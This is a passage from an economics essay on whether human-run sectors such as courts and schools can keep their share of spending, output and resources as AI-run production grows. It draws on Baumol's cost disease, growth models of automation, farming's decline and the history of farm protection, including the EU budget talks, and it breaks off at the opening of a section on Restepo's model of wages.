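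Measured GDP also depends on the order of events. Suppose the quartets disappear after some years. The country then has as much food as it would have had if nobody had invented them, but its real GDP is lower. Dividing a sector's output by real GDP would therefore give different shares for two countries that produce the same things today.

Going back to fixed base-year prices would not help. Trammell objects that if someone turned the oceans into orange juice, output at the old prices would rise enormously, though people would gain little besides free orange juice. Rising GDP can also mislead. Horii's *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (2024) shows that measured GDP can keep growing even if the quantity, quality and variety of goods do not grow exponentially.

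These examples prove that GDP can mislead, but not how often it will. Trammell accepts that GDP tracks prosperity well across countries at a given time and within a country over time, and he thinks that full automation could make measured growth explode. He also sees about a one in three chance that some good in fixed supply will permanently hold back GDP before its growth rate has risen more than tenfold. His candidates for such a good include aspects of governance and "the human touch", the kinds of service that a society might protect.

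Trammell notes that a ban on human labor would remove some of these bottlenecks and make measured growth explosive again, even though people would be worse off. A government that judged its policies by GDP growth would therefore have a reason to stop protecting human-run sectors, even if citizens highly valued human judges and teachers.

### Who commands electricity, computing power and investment?

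Physical measures of resources avoid many of these problems with prices. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that AI's electricity cost $11.9 billion in 2025. At the around 8 or 9 cents per kilowatt-hour that US industrial customers pay, this would buy about 140 billion kilowatt-hours, or a little over 3 percent of the country's consumption. AI's share of electricity is therefore roughly four times its share of GDP, which already matters to other users competing for power.

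Electricity use understates how fast AI's capacity is growing, because chips become more efficient. In 2025, AI's electricity costs doubled while its computing power tripled. Figures for all data centers are a poor substitute for figures on AI, because data centers also run email, video and ordinary business software. Some of the power used by AI data centers doesn't reach the chips. Epoch AI reports that specialized AI facilities drew 14 percent more electricity in 2023 than their computing equipment used, compared with 43 percent more for American data centers overall.

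Computing power is a more direct measure of what AI systems can do, but the H100-equivalent is based on calculations per second, so it misses improvements in memory, the connections between chips, and algorithms. For a protected sector, total computing power matters less than who can direct it. A school system that rents computing power from an AI company, for example, can use it only on that company's terms. Data on large chip clusters can help show who owns the hardware, but they are incomplete, and Epoch AI has to estimate hardware costs that companies do not publish.

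Investment is the hardest of these shares to interpret. The $109.6 billion of training in Korinek and McKelvey's estimates is about 2 percent of American private investment, which is somewhat over $5 trillion a year. That figure leaves out chips and data centers, which cancel out of AI GDP. It also doesn't show who decided to spend the money. People still approve most spending on data centers, so investment *in* AI is not yet investment *by* an AI-run sector. In the future, an AI system might manage a fund that buys farmland, but the national accounts would record only a purchase of farmland, because they classify investment by type of asset and by industry, not by whether a person or an AI system made the decision.

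Shares of electricity and computing power have the same limitation. A hospital's diagnostic system and an AI-run mine may use the same data center, where the electricity meter records only their combined use. Measuring control of resources would require knowing who decides how each resource is used and whether anyone can overrule them.

### Matching the measure to the question

The nominal share is the right measure for questions about money, such as whether schools can afford to keep their teachers or how much tax a sector can pay. Wages and taxes are paid at current prices, so it doesn't matter to the treasury that AI output would have been worth trillions at the prices of two years earlier.

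For questions about production, the growth of human-run output relative to AI-run output is a more reliable measure than a real share. When each sector makes a single product, as in the hearings example, this measure doesn't depend on the base year. When each sector makes many products, analysts can compare chained indexes for the two sectors without adding them together. Neither method can show what share of total output people still produce, because that share depends on the prices used to combine different products.

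Questions about physical capacity, such as whether the AI-run sector could expand without other sectors' cooperation, require figures on energy, computing power and land. Trammell also recommends energy consumption for tracking how fast a civilization uses up its available resources. He prefers to track how well off people are with a measure that he and Jones derive from interest rates and from how much people will pay to reduce their risk of death. By that measure, American welfare has risen roughly five- to sevenfold since 1940, although the result is sensitive to the interest rate they use. Welfare could keep rising even if human-run sectors' share fell on every measure.

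For a protected sector, the most informative comparison may be between its nominal share and its resource control. If courts and schools keep their share of spending while their share of energy and computing power shrinks, their income is not giving them lasting control of the economy's resources. Whether they lose influence as a result depends on how decisions are made, which none of these shares can measure.

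## Does Baumol's cost disease keep the human-run share high?

A human-run sector whose output falls behind the rest of the economy can keep its share of spending only if its relative price rises. Baumol's cost disease is the best-known reason to expect this. In *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, the American economist William Baumol (1967) argued that services whose productivity hardly grows become ever more expensive, because their employers must match the wages that workers could earn in faster-growing industries. A string quartet takes as many players and as much time to perform as it did in 1800, but musicians today would not accept the wages of 1800. If courts and schools became more expensive in the same way while AI-run production grew, their share of spending could hold steady or rise even as their share of output fell sharply.

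### Two sectors and one wage

Baumol's model has two sectors, and labor is the only input in both. In the slow sector, an hour of work always produces the same amount. In the fast sector, output per hour grows at a constant rate r. If an hour of work initially produces one unit of either product, then after t years

Q_slow = L_slow

Q_fast = L_fast × e^(rt),

where Q is output and L is hours worked.

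Workers can move freely between the sectors, so both must pay the same wage. If the fast product has a price of 1, an hour of work in the fast sector earns e^(rt), and the slow sector must pay that much too. Each unit of the slow product still takes an hour to make, so its price is also e^(rt). That price rises without limit relative to the fast product's, and at r = 2 percent it is 7.4 times as high after a century.

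Wages are the only cost and are the same everywhere, so each sector's share of spending equals its share of workers. Suppose buyers insist on a fixed ratio of the two products, however expensive the slow one becomes. The fast sector needs fewer and fewer workers to maintain that ratio, and the rest move to the slow sector. If the slow sector starts with 20 percent of workers and r is 2 percent, it has 40 percent after 50 years and 65 percent after 100, and its share approaches 100 percent. Growth slows as workers leave the sector where productivity is improving, in this example from 1.6 percent a year to 0.7 percent over the century.

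If buyers don't insist on a fixed ratio, they buy relatively less of the slow product as its price rises. Baumol expected some such products to decline and perhaps vanish. How much less they buy depends on σ. The ratio of slow-sector to fast-sector spending changes by a factor of e^((1 − σ)rt), so the slow sector's share again rises if σ is below 1 and falls if σ is above 1. The table shows the same example after 100 years, where σ = 0 means a fixed ratio.

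| σ | Slow sector's share of workers and spending (start = 20%) | Slow sector's output (start = 1) | Ratio of slow to fast output (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 3.2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 2.0 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 20% | 1 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 3% | 0.16 | 0.02 |

The cost disease therefore always raises the price of the slow sector's product, but it doesn't always raise the sector's share. At σ = 2, the product becomes as expensive as in the other rows, yet the sector's share falls almost to zero.

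### Evidence from American industries

In *Baumol's Diseases* (2008), the economist William Nordhaus tested the model on several dozen American industries with data from 1948 to 2001. He compared each industry's productivity growth with the growth of its prices, output and employment. As Baumol's model predicts, industries whose productivity grew one percentage point a year faster had prices that grew almost one point slower, so buyers received nearly all of the gain.

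Nordhaus also found that the real output of slow-growing industries fell relative to the rest of the economy, so buyers did not keep the quantities in a fixed ratio. But these industries' prices rose enough to increase their share of spending, which held back overall productivity growth. The American record from this period looks most like the row for σ = 0.5, where the share of spending rises and the share of output falls.

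Health care, the largest example, rose from about 5 percent of American GDP in 1960 to about 18 percent in 2024 in the federal government's accounts. Education rose from about 3 percent in 1950 to about 7 percent in recent years, according to the National Center for Education Statistics, though most of that increase came before 1970. Neither figure isolates Baumol's mechanism, because health spending also grew as the population aged and doctors had more treatments to offer, and education spending also grew as more people stayed in school. Business investment in computer equipment and software, by contrast, is only around 4 percent of GDP, according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*.

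Government services are closer to what a society might protect. In a 1996 article, Ferris and West examined the cost of American government services between 1959 and 1989. They attribute about two-thirds of the increase to slower productivity growth in the public sector and about a third to changes in wages across sectors, according to the summary in Popik's *Baumol's Disease*, a compilation of sources on the term. The wage changes don't fit the simplest version of the model, in which wages are always equal across sectors.

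Estimates of σ come from research on structural change, the long shift of spending and employment from farming to manufacturing to services. In their 2013 paper *Two Perspectives on Preferences and Structural Transformation*, Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi estimated σ between farm products, manufactured goods and services from American data since 1947. Their estimate is about 0.85 when sectors are defined by what customers buy, so that a restaurant meal, for example, counts entirely as a service, but close to zero when the ingredients count as farming and only the cooking and serving count as services.

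Suppose services start with half of all spending and their relative price rises tenfold. Their share rises to only about 59 percent if σ is 0.85, but to 91 percent if σ is 0. In *Structural Change with Long-Run Income and Price Effects* (2021), Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri also find a σ below 1, using household surveys from the United States and India and national data from 39 countries. However, they attribute most of the shift toward services to rising incomes rather than to prices.

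Like Jones and Tonetti's σ among tasks, these estimates can't show whether people would insist on a human provider. Suppose the cost disease raised spending on legal disputes from 1 percent of the economy to 3 percent, and AI arbitrators then took over nine-tenths of that spending. Human judges would be left with 0.3 percent. A low σ between goods and services protects a service's share of the economy, but human providers keep their part of it only if the σ between them and AI systems is also low.

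### AI as the fast sector

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, adapt Baumol's idea to an economy in which machines gradually take over production. In their model, GDP combines many goods, with σ below 1 between them. People make some of the goods, and machines make the rest without any human labor. Let β be the fraction of goods that machines make, K the amount of capital and L the amount of labor. Then

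capital's share of income / labor's share = (β / (1 − β))^(1/σ) × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ).

Two forces move this ratio in opposite directions. As machines take over the production of more goods, β rises and so does capital's share. But as capital accumulates, machine-made goods become cheaper, which lowers capital's share because σ is below 1.

Suppose σ is 0.5, machines make half of all goods, and there is twice as much capital as labor, measured in units that do the same amount of work. Capital's share is then one-third. If capital grows tenfold and machines take over no new goods, its share falls to about 5 percent. To bring it back to one-third, machines would have to make about 76 percent of all goods (β), up from 50 percent.

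Aghion and his co-authors also give an example in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human-made goods every year. People end up making a vanishing fraction of all goods but still earn around two-thirds of GDP, because the goods they make are essential and expensive. The GDP share of any industry that machines have already taken over declines. This result is about the labor share, and it applies to a protected sector only if that sector is among the last to stay human. Aghion and his co-authors say that economists don't know enough about how automation proceeds to predict which force will be stronger.

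### What if automation had stopped in 1950?

Jones and Tonetti estimate how these forces have worked in the United States. They divide growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labor and capital can't account for, into two parts:

productivity growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement).

Baseline growth includes people getting better at their tasks and any gains unrelated to automation. The term in parentheses is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs. This gap is at least 3 percentage points a year in every sector that Jones and Tonetti study, and 3.6 points for American private business since 1950. Capital received about 35 percent of income, so the gap added about 1.3 points a year to productivity growth. Baseline growth was slightly below zero, so total productivity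 growth was 1.2 percent a year.

This gap explains why stopping automation in 1950 would have prevented 87 percent of productivity growth. In this scenario, the tasks that machines already did become so cheap that capital's share of income falls almost to zero by 2023, instead of rising to 42 percent. People therefore receive nearly all income, but the economy is less than half as productive as the real one. This extreme case of the cost disease shows how protecting all existing human work could give people a very large share of a much smaller total.

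The estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. If σ between tasks is 0.1 instead of 0.3, the lost growth falls to 57 percent. If firms automated tasks at half the rate that ChatGPT's research tool reported, the gap in private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. The result also holds only if the tasks firms automated were, on average, at least as expensive to do by hand as those they left to people.

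The direction of the result is more convincing than any of the specific numbers, which have already changed between drafts. Jones and Tonetti's January 2026 draft put the gap at 5 points or more and the loss from freezing automation at essentially all productivity growth. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of their February talk, put automation's contribution to past growth at around half. The figures of 3 points and 87 percent come from the March version, which they still describe as preliminary.

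### The limit on what free inputs can add

The same reasoning limits how much richer a country can become by making one input free. Suppose an input accounts for a fraction s of all costs, and AI makes it available in unlimited quantities. If σ is below 1 and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

The formula follows from the CES function, in which each input has a negative exponent when σ is below 1. A scarce input therefore adds a large term to the sum, which lowers output. An unlimited input's term is zero, so output then depends only on the remaining terms, which make up a fraction 1 − s of the original sum.

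At σ = 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the limit is 1/(1 − s). Software accounts for about 2 percent of GDP, so Jones tells audiences that infinite software would make Americans only 2 percent richer. For larger inputs, 1/(1 − s) is often a poor guide because the limit changes quickly with σ. If AI made a third of all inputs free, output would rise by a little under 20 percent at σ = 0.3 and by 50 percent at σ = 0.5, and it would more than triple at σ = 0.75. At σ = 1 there is no limit. Conversable Economist reports a calculation by Jones in which AI replaces half of all inputs and GDP rises by only 19 percent, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.2.

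As the free input becomes unlimited, its share of spending falls to zero and the remaining inputs receive everything. If a third of inputs became free at σ = 0.3, the other two-thirds would receive all the income, but the economy would grow by less than 20 percent. The low σ causes both the high share for human work and the small gain from AI.

The formula holds the supply of every other input fixed, so it leaves out what happens to the people who used to do the work that AI now does for free. If those people moved into the remaining tasks, as Binder expects, output would rise further.

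### Does a ban make human work essential?

In *AI and Economic Growth*, a 2025 talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones said that bottlenecks and work that people reserve for humans would command high prices. Work reserved for humans isn't always a bottleneck. If a law reserves judging for people but firms can settle their disputes through AI arbitration, a shortage of judges doesn't hold back production, and the courts don't receive the income that scarce work earns in Baumol's model.

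A different law could create a true bottleneck. If no factory could ship its products without a human inspector's signature, inspectors would limit output throughout the AI-run sector and could earn a large part of its income. But that law would slow the whole economy, and every factory owner would have a reason to oppose it. A ban on AI teachers would burden the AI-run sector much less.

The cost disease also raises wages differently when the fast sector hires almost nobody. In Baumol's model, a school must pay its teachers more because they could work in a factory instead, but an AI-run factory wouldn't offer them jobs. Teachers' pay could still rise if people who had grown rich from AI-run production competed for a limited number of human teachers. They would have to want a human teacher specifically, since otherwise they would pay no more than the price of an AI one.

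In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, capital's long-run share of income depends heavily on whether some tasks always need people. If machines eventually do every task, capital's share rises to 100 percent. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, capital's share eventually falls to zero. If the fraction of tasks that need people shrinks toward zero without ever reaching it, capital's share settles at around 36 percent. If machines keep improving at their historical pace, growth looks almost the same in all three cases for the next 75 years, so no one could tell from growth during that period which case a country was in.

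Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that σ will stop mattering for human work once the weak links are no longer human. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match people at general physical labor by about 2030, after which shortages of inputs such as energy would limit growth. That date is a personal forecast and may be far too early, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Under Baumol's mechanism, income flows to whatever is scarce and essential, and in an AI-run economy the owners of power plants or land could receive the income that used to go to workers.

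High prices also give companies a reason to remove the bottleneck. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that innovation in Jones and Tonetti's model improves all tasks generally, whereas real companies would direct their research at the tasks holding them back. He also points out that the model leaves out digital workers, AI systems that could multiply and do the work of the slow-growing human labor force. A legal ban would keep such systems out of protected work, but companies could still develop close substitutes that the law doesn't cover.

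Coey also objects that the model assigns each task to either a person or a machine, when people and AI systems may do many tasks together. If working together made human-run output grow faster, its price would rise less. With σ below 1, the sector's share of spending would then be lower than the cost disease implies, even though people would get more from it.

Even where the cost disease keeps the human share of income high, it doesn't keep the human share of output high. In the simulation where 3 percent of tasks always need people, workers end up with all the income, while machines do the other 97 percent of tasks in practically unlimited quantities.

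### Higher pay for the same service

When a slow sector keeps its share of spending, much of the extra money goes into pay. In the σ = 1 row of the table, the sector's workforce and output are unchanged after a century, but each worker earns 7.4 times as much, measured in the fast product. At σ = 0.5, spending on the slow product rises about 15-fold, but people get only twice as much of it. If the courts followed the σ = 1 row, judges would be much richer but would hear no more cases.

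The higher pay is still necessary to keep the service going. If pay elsewhere rises 2 percent a year and a legislature raises the court budget only with inflation, the courts must either let judges' pay fall behind or employ fewer judges. After 50 years, keeping the same number of judges at competitive salaries would take a budget 2.7 times as large, an increase taxpayers might easily mistake for waste.

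A country can afford these rising costs because its fast sector keeps producing more with the same amount of labor, but individual families may not be able to. *Revisiting Baumol's Disease* (2023) examines what can be done when poorer people can no longer pay for some personal services as incomes become more unequal. The problem could be severe if most of the income from AI-run production went to a small group of owners. They might pay so much for human tutors, nurses and lawyers that the human-run share of spending stayed high, while most people could afford only AI services.

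## What does agriculture's decline show?

Farming has kept growing for two centuries but has lost nearly all of its share of the economy. In 1850 farming employed most American workers, and in 2025 it employed about one in 66. Its share of output also fell in the United States and in Britain, where the decline started earlier.

| Farming's share of | US employment | US GDP | British employment | British national income |
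|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1850 | 60% | – | 22% | 20% |
| About 1900 | 41% | – | 9% | 6% |
| About 1930 | 22% | 8% | 6% | 4% |
| About 1970 | 4% | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| Latest | 1.5% | 0.8% | about 1% | under 1% |

The American employment figure for 1850 comes from Visual Capitalist, and the 2025 figure comes from World Bank data in HistorySaid's *United States Agriculture Employment*. The American figures for 1900 to 1970 come from a 2005 history of farm policy by Dimitri, Effland and Conklin, economists at the US Department of Agriculture. The British figures up to 1900 are Deane and Cole's, and the later ones are approximate.

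The early numbers are uncertain by several percentage points. The blog post *Share of US labor force working in agriculture* puts the American share at 64 percent in 1840 but gives no source. Our World in Data warns that surveys of businesses can badly undercount farm employment because they miss the self-employed and unpaid family workers. Errors of this size hardly matter when the share fell from 60 percent to 1.5 percent.

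Farm output grew throughout agriculture's relative decline. The economic historian Robert Gallman estimated that U.S. farm output rose about fivefold between 1839 and 1899, but its share of the country's output of physical goods fell from 72 percent to 33 because mining, construction and especially manufacturing grew much faster. According to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Productivity Growth in U.S. Agriculture*, farm output grew 1.52 percent a year between 1948 and 2023, roughly tripling over the period.

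### Why the share fell

Real GDP grew about tenfold over those 75 years, so farm output fell to about a third of its former size relative to the economy. Farm prices rose at less than half the rate of prices in general between 1948 and 2004, according to *Productivity Growth Drives Expanded Agricultural Production* (Kassel, MacDonald and Wang, 2008). With general inflation of around 3.5 percent a year, half that rate would make farm products about 60 percent cheaper relative to everything else over that period. A third of the relative quantity at 40 percent of the relative price is about an eighth of the old share of GDP. The actual fall was close to that, from about 8 percent of GDP for farming, forestry and fishing in the late 1940s to about 1 percent.

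Prices fell because farms needed less labor. American farms cut their use of labor by 76 percent and land by 28 percent between 1948 and 2023, while more than doubling their use of purchased inputs such as fertilizer, fuel and feed, according to the Economic Research Service. Output per hour of work in 2017 was about 17 times its 1948 level, according to AgNews 890.

Automation accounts for much of the growth in farm productivity. In the January 2026 version of their paper, Jones and Tonetti put that growth at 3.3 percent a year since 1950, compared with 1.2 percent for all private business. They estimate that freezing automation at its 1950 level would have reduced farming's growth by at least 39 percent. The Economic Research Service's figure is only 1.4 percent a year because it counts inputs differently, but farm productivity grew relatively fast by either measure.

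Demand for food grew more slowly than incomes. The German statistician Ernst Engel observed in 1857 that families spend a smaller fraction of their income on food as they grow richer. American households spent about 43 percent of their budgets on food in 1901 and about 13 percent in 2023. Much of today's food spending pays for processing, shops and restaurants.

A simple approximation combines the effects of income and price:

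yearly change in share ≈ (η − 1) × income growth + (1 − ε) × price growth.

Here η is the percentage by which people buy more food when their income rises 1 percent, and ε is the percentage by which they buy less when its price rises 1 percent. Price growth is relative to other goods. Suppose income per person grows 2 percent a year, food's relative price falls 1.5 percent a year, η is 0.2 and ε is 0.1. The first term is then −1.6 percent and the second −1.35 percent, so food's share shrinks by about 3 percent a year, or nearly nine-tenths over 75 years. These values of η and ε are only illustrative, but they imply that food consumption per person grows about half a percent a year, close to the rate at which American farm output per person has grown.

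### Which sector resembles farming?

In Baumol's model, farming is a sector with fast productivity growth, so its counterpart is the AI-run sector. If people eventually have nearly all the AI services they want, that sector could produce more every year while its share of total spending shrinks, as farming's did. For a court or school whose relative price is rising, the second term of the formula is positive if ε is below 1, so that term raises the sector's share.

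Farming therefore shows that a sector can grow every decade and still become a tiny part of the economy, but it is poor evidence that a slow, labor-intensive sector would lose its share of spending.

Farming does resemble a protected human-run sector on one measure, the real share. Its output grew about half as fast as the economy's, as the output of human judges or teachers might. But farms could have produced more. For decades, the American government and later the European Union paid farmers to leave land idle because farmers were growing more than they could sell. Courts with a fixed number of judges, by contrast, would grow more slowly than the economy even if people wanted many more hearings.

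People who left farming could also find work in factories and offices, which usually paid better. An AI-run sector might need almost no workers, so agriculture's decline gives little reassurance about what would happen to people who lost work to it.

### Support for farmers grew as farming shrank

In many countries, farmers became better able to get help from governments as their share of the economy shrank. In *The Political Economy of Agricultural Protection* (1986), the economists Kym Anderson and Yujiro Hayami, with several co-authors, studied Japan, South Korea and Taiwan as they industrialized. Japanese farm prices were less than 20 percent above world prices in 1955 and more than 80 percent above them by 1980. South Korea kept farm prices below world levels in the 1950s, in effect taxing its farmers to feed its cities, but by 1980 it was paying them about twice the world price. Over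 the same decades, farm workers in both countries went from around half or more of the workforce to a much smaller minority.

Anderson later found the same pattern across a much larger set of countries, with poor countries tending to tax farmers and rich ones to subsidize them. China has since followed this pattern. It abolished its ancient farm tax in 2006, and by 2021–23 it accounted for 37 percent of all farm support in 54 countries, according to Seed World's *OECD Urges Countries to Shift Agricultural Subsidies Toward Innovation* (2024). The United States, India and the EU each accounted for 13 to 15 percent.

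The trend is not universal. New Zealand abolished nearly all its farm subsidies in the mid-1980s, when farming made up a much larger share of its economy than of Japan's. In rich countries as a group, support has fallen relative to farm income since the late 1980s. Agro Napló's *OECD agricultural policies should shift from price support* reports that government support across 52 countries fell from 21 percent of farmers' receipts to 16 percent over the twenty years to 2014–16, although it was rising in some emerging economies. Protection seems to have grown while countries were industrializing and then weakened in many of them as farming shrank further.

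More recently, support has grown again. The OECD's *Agricultural Policy Monitoring and Evaluation 2026* (2026), a yearly review by an organization of mostly rich countries, puts total support in 56 countries at a record of more than $950 billion in 2025, nearly 15 percent above 2023. Higher prices and production can raise the dollar total, but support also rose relative to the value of farm production, from 17.6 percent to 19.1 percent, according to OECD figures in Libnanews' *Agricultural Support* (2026). Much of the increase in OECD countries was disaster relief and other payments from government budgets, so it may not last.

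### Why a small sector can win support

The American economist Mancur Olson offered the best-known explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A group that would gain V from a policy, divided equally among n members, can rely on a member to lobby unprompted only if that member's gain exceeds the cost of lobbying, c:

V / n > c.

As farmers become fewer, each one gains more from a subsidy of a given size and so has more reason to lobby for it. Suppose a subsidy is worth €1 billion and lobbying for it costs one person €5,000. If 100,000 farmers share the subsidy, each gains €10,000, so a farmer would profit even from lobbying alone. If a million farmers share it, each gains only €1,000 and would rather leave the lobbying to others. The 200 million taxpayers who fund it lose €5 each, so hardly any will fight it.

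Olson's condition can't be the full explanation, because Japanese and French farmers were well organized when there were still millions of them. He argued that large groups organize by offering services that only members get. The American Farm Bureau, for example, gained members partly by selling them insurance and giving them access to technical advice.

Anderson's explanation focuses on the people who pay for farm support. If farming makes up 40 percent of national income and the government wants to raise farmers' incomes by half, everyone else must give up a third of theirs. If farming is 10 percent of income, the others give up about 6 percent, and if it is 2 percent, about 1 percent. Expensive food also matters less to employers in a rich country. In a poor country, where workers may spend half their wages on food, a grain tariff pushes up wages, so factory owners have a strong reason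 to oppose it.

The cost to each taxpayer falls this way only if the sector's share of spending falls. If the cost disease kept up the nominal share of schools and courts, they would remain expensive, and taxpayers would have more reason to resist supporting them. A human-run sector that had shrunk to a thousandth of the economy would be cheap to support, which could make its protection more secure.

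Electoral systems helped farmers as well. People moved to the cities faster than parliaments redrew their districts. Japan's Supreme Court found in 1976 that a vote in some rural districts had been worth almost five times a vote in the most crowded urban one. In the US Senate, thinly populated farm states have as many seats as California. Teachers or nurses would not benefit from these rules in the same way, because they live wherever other people live.

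A declining sector may also lobby harder than a growing one. Richard Baldwin and Frédéric Robert-Nicoud argued in a 2007 paper that subsidies to a growing industry attract new firms, which compete away the gains. In a shrinking industry, prices are too low for newcomers to recover the cost of entering, so existing firms keep the gains.

### The repeal of the Corn Laws

The repeal of Britain's Corn Laws is the classic case of a farm interest losing. A law of 1815 kept foreign wheat out of the British market until the domestic price reached 80 shillings a quarter (eight bushels), a very high price. Parliament later replaced the ban with duties that fell as the price rose. In 1846 the prime minister, Robert Peel, persuaded Parliament to phase out the duties over three years, though most of his own party voted against it.

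Farming still produced about a fifth of Britain's national income, many times its share in any rich country today. Anderson's account of costs fits this case better than economic share does, because share alone would have made British landowners much more influential than modern European farmers. Bread took a large part of working families' wages, and manufacturers funded the Anti-Corn Law League, a national campaign, because they wanted cheaper food for their workers and larger export markets.

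Landowners also still controlled both houses of Parliament, so they voted for the repeal themselves. Peel argued that a timely concession would protect the landed class from more radical demands, and the Irish potato famine made taxes on food hard to defend. The political scientist Cheryl Schonhardt-Bailey adds that many landowners had by then invested in railways and industry, so they stood to gain from free trade. A group may not fight for its shrinking sector if it has large stakes in the one that is growing.

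The landowners' power declined slowly after that. Grain from the American prairies cut the price of wheat by more than half between the early 1870s and the mid-1890s, and rents fell. Governments brought in the secret ballot in 1872, gave most farm laborers the vote in 1884 and taxed large estates more heavily from 1894. In 1911 the House of Lords, where landowners were strongest, lost its power to veto most laws. Falling income weakened landowners, but wider voting rights would have done so even if rents had held up, and historians can't cleanly separate the two causes.

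Unlike Britain, Germany and France responded to the same cheap grain by raising tariffs, Germany in 1879 and France in 1892, both with strong support from farmers or landowners. Britain went back to supporting farmers with the Wheat Act of 1932 and guaranteed prices from 1947, when farming employed about one worker in 20. British farmers won this support even though far wealthier landowners had failed to keep their protection in 1846.

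### The fight over the EU budget for 2028–34

The Common Agricultural Policy (CAP), the EU's system of farm support, took about two-thirds of EU spending in 1980 and a little under a third of the long-term budget for 2021–27. That is still a large share for a sector that accounts for only a little over 1 percent of the EU's GDP and about 4 percent of its jobs. But the CAP is less than 1 percent of all public spending in the EU, because the EU budget is only about 1 percent of the member states' income and governments pay for schools, pensions and hospitals out of national budgets.

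Negotiations over the next EU budget show what farmers can still achieve. In 2025 the European Commission proposed merging farm funds with regional and other funds into one national plan for each country, with around €300 billion reserved to support farmers' incomes and respond to crises (The Brussels Times, *EU ministers propose shake-up of farm subsidies*). In October 2026 Ireland, which was chairing the talks, kept the Commission's figure of €293.7 billion, and Farm Europe's *EU Budget* (2026), from a think tank close to the farm sector, said it was false that the CAP was safe.

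On November 21, António Costa, the president of the European Council, proposed a total budget of about €1.78 trillion, 10 percent less than the Commission had wanted, but he raised the guaranteed amount for farming. The agricultural economist Alan Matthews calculates that the plan reserves another €49.3 billion for farming, for a total of about €343 billion, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *ΚΑΠ* (2026). That is an increase of about 17 percent.

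The plan would still give farmers less than they receive now. The Spanish farm union ASAJA, quoted in Agroinformacion's *El Consejo Europeo insiste en aprobar unas cuentas*, estimates that direct payments would fall by 10 percent after inflation and rural development money by half, a combined loss of almost a fifth. ASAJA has an interest in making the cut look large, and countries could add money from the rest of their national plans. Guaranteed farm spending would be about 19 percent of the budget. In LaPresse's *Ue, Costa propone bilancio* (2026), Costa says his plan would raise funding for competitiveness by 120 percent and for defense by 232 percent over the same period.

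France rejected the plan the day it appeared because it did not guarantee farmers' incomes (The News International, *France rejects new EU budget proposal over farm funding cuts*, 2026). The summit on November 26 and 27 ended without a deal. A group of 17 countries defended farm and regional money, while a group of seven, including Germany and the Netherlands, pressed for a smaller budget (Zhu, Zhang and Zhang, *Special EU summit lays bare divisions over long-term budget, Ukraine funding*, 2026). Costa said afterwards that a large majority of governments opposed limiting those funds (enikos.gr, *Κόστα*). Every member state must approve the budget, and leaders planned to try again on December 17 and 18 (Hürriyet Daily News, *EU leaders fail to agree on seven-year budget*).

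Farmers blockaded Brussels during the summit, but their pressure is only one reason governments defend the CAP. Spain, Poland and Romania also want to keep it because it brings them money from richer members, and they might fight as hard for any other fund that did the same. The talks are therefore better evidence that veto rights can protect an old spending program than that farmers are powerful.

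Farmers' influence is also mostly limited to farming, though it is far greater than their share of GDP would suggest. They slowed the decline of their funding, and in 2024 their protests helped persuade the Commission to withdraw a law that would have halved pesticide use. They have had much less say over where the growing part of the budget goes.

### Who gained from protection?

Decades of support did not keep most farm workers in farming. The United States had about 6.8 million farms in 1935 and 1.9 million in 2022. The EU lost more than a third of its farms between 2005 and 2020, even though the Common Agricultural Policy was in place throughout. Subsidies probably slowed the exit, but they also helped the remaining farmers buy machines and their neighbors' land.

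The EU pays much of its farm support by the hectare, so large farms get most of it, and about 80 percent of direct payments go to 20 percent of recipients. Costa's plan would cap the main income payment at €300,000 per farm, with an exception for young farmers, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. Subsidies also benefit landlords. The economist Barrett Kirwan estimated in 2009 that American farmers who rent their land pass about a quarter of each subsidy dollar on to its owner through higher rents.

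Consumers paid much of the cost. Policies that raise food prices took an estimated $204 billion a year from them in 2023–25, according to WAM's *OECD* (2026). Public spending on agricultural research, infrastructure and similar services fell from 4.6 percent of the value of farm production in the early 2000s to 2.4 percent. The farm lobby was better at securing income for existing producers than at securing investment in the sector's future.

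Farm policy could preserve farms without preserving farm jobs because it rarely required people to do the work by hand. A farmer with a bigger tractor and no employees still qualified for the subsidy. A law that reserved judging or teaching for people would prevent machines from replacing workers in this way, but a law that only funded courts and schools would not. A school could keep its full budget with a handful of teachers supervising AI tutors.

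## Can human work keep its price once AI can replace it?

How much a law that reserves a job for people is worth to the workers depends on what they would earn without it. Restrepo's model gives a precise answer for an economy that has no such laws. It starts from one equation:

X = L + Q/α

X is the amount of one kind of work, such as teaching algebra. L is the number of people doing it, Q is the compute that firms assign to it, and α is the amount of compute needed to do one person's work. If α is 50, then 10 teachers and 500 units of compute do as much teaching as 20 teachers.

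Restrepo assumes that every kind of work eventually has a finite α that settles at a constant level, which is how he defines artificial general intelligence (AGI). He also assumes that total compute grows without limit, though it is finite at any moment. For physical work, he counts energy as part of compute. AI can therefore do any job, but because compute is scarce, firms will use it only where it is worth most.

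He then divides work into two kinds, according to what an economy needs in order to grow forever:

- Work is a *bottleneck* if, whenever output grows without limit, either the amount of that work or its marginal product (the output that one more unit would add) must also grow without limit.
- Work is *supplementary* if output can grow without limit while both the amount of that work and its marginal product stay below some fixed ceiling.

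In a competitive economy, marginal product determines price, so bottleneck work that doesn't expand keeps getting more expensive. Restrepo gives energy production, feeding and sheltering people, science, logistics and policing as examples of bottleneck work, and crafts, hospitality, design, customer support and judicial work as examples of supplementary work. He calls these lists illustrative, because the boundary depends on what people will want and what alternatives they will have.

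### Why wages stop following output

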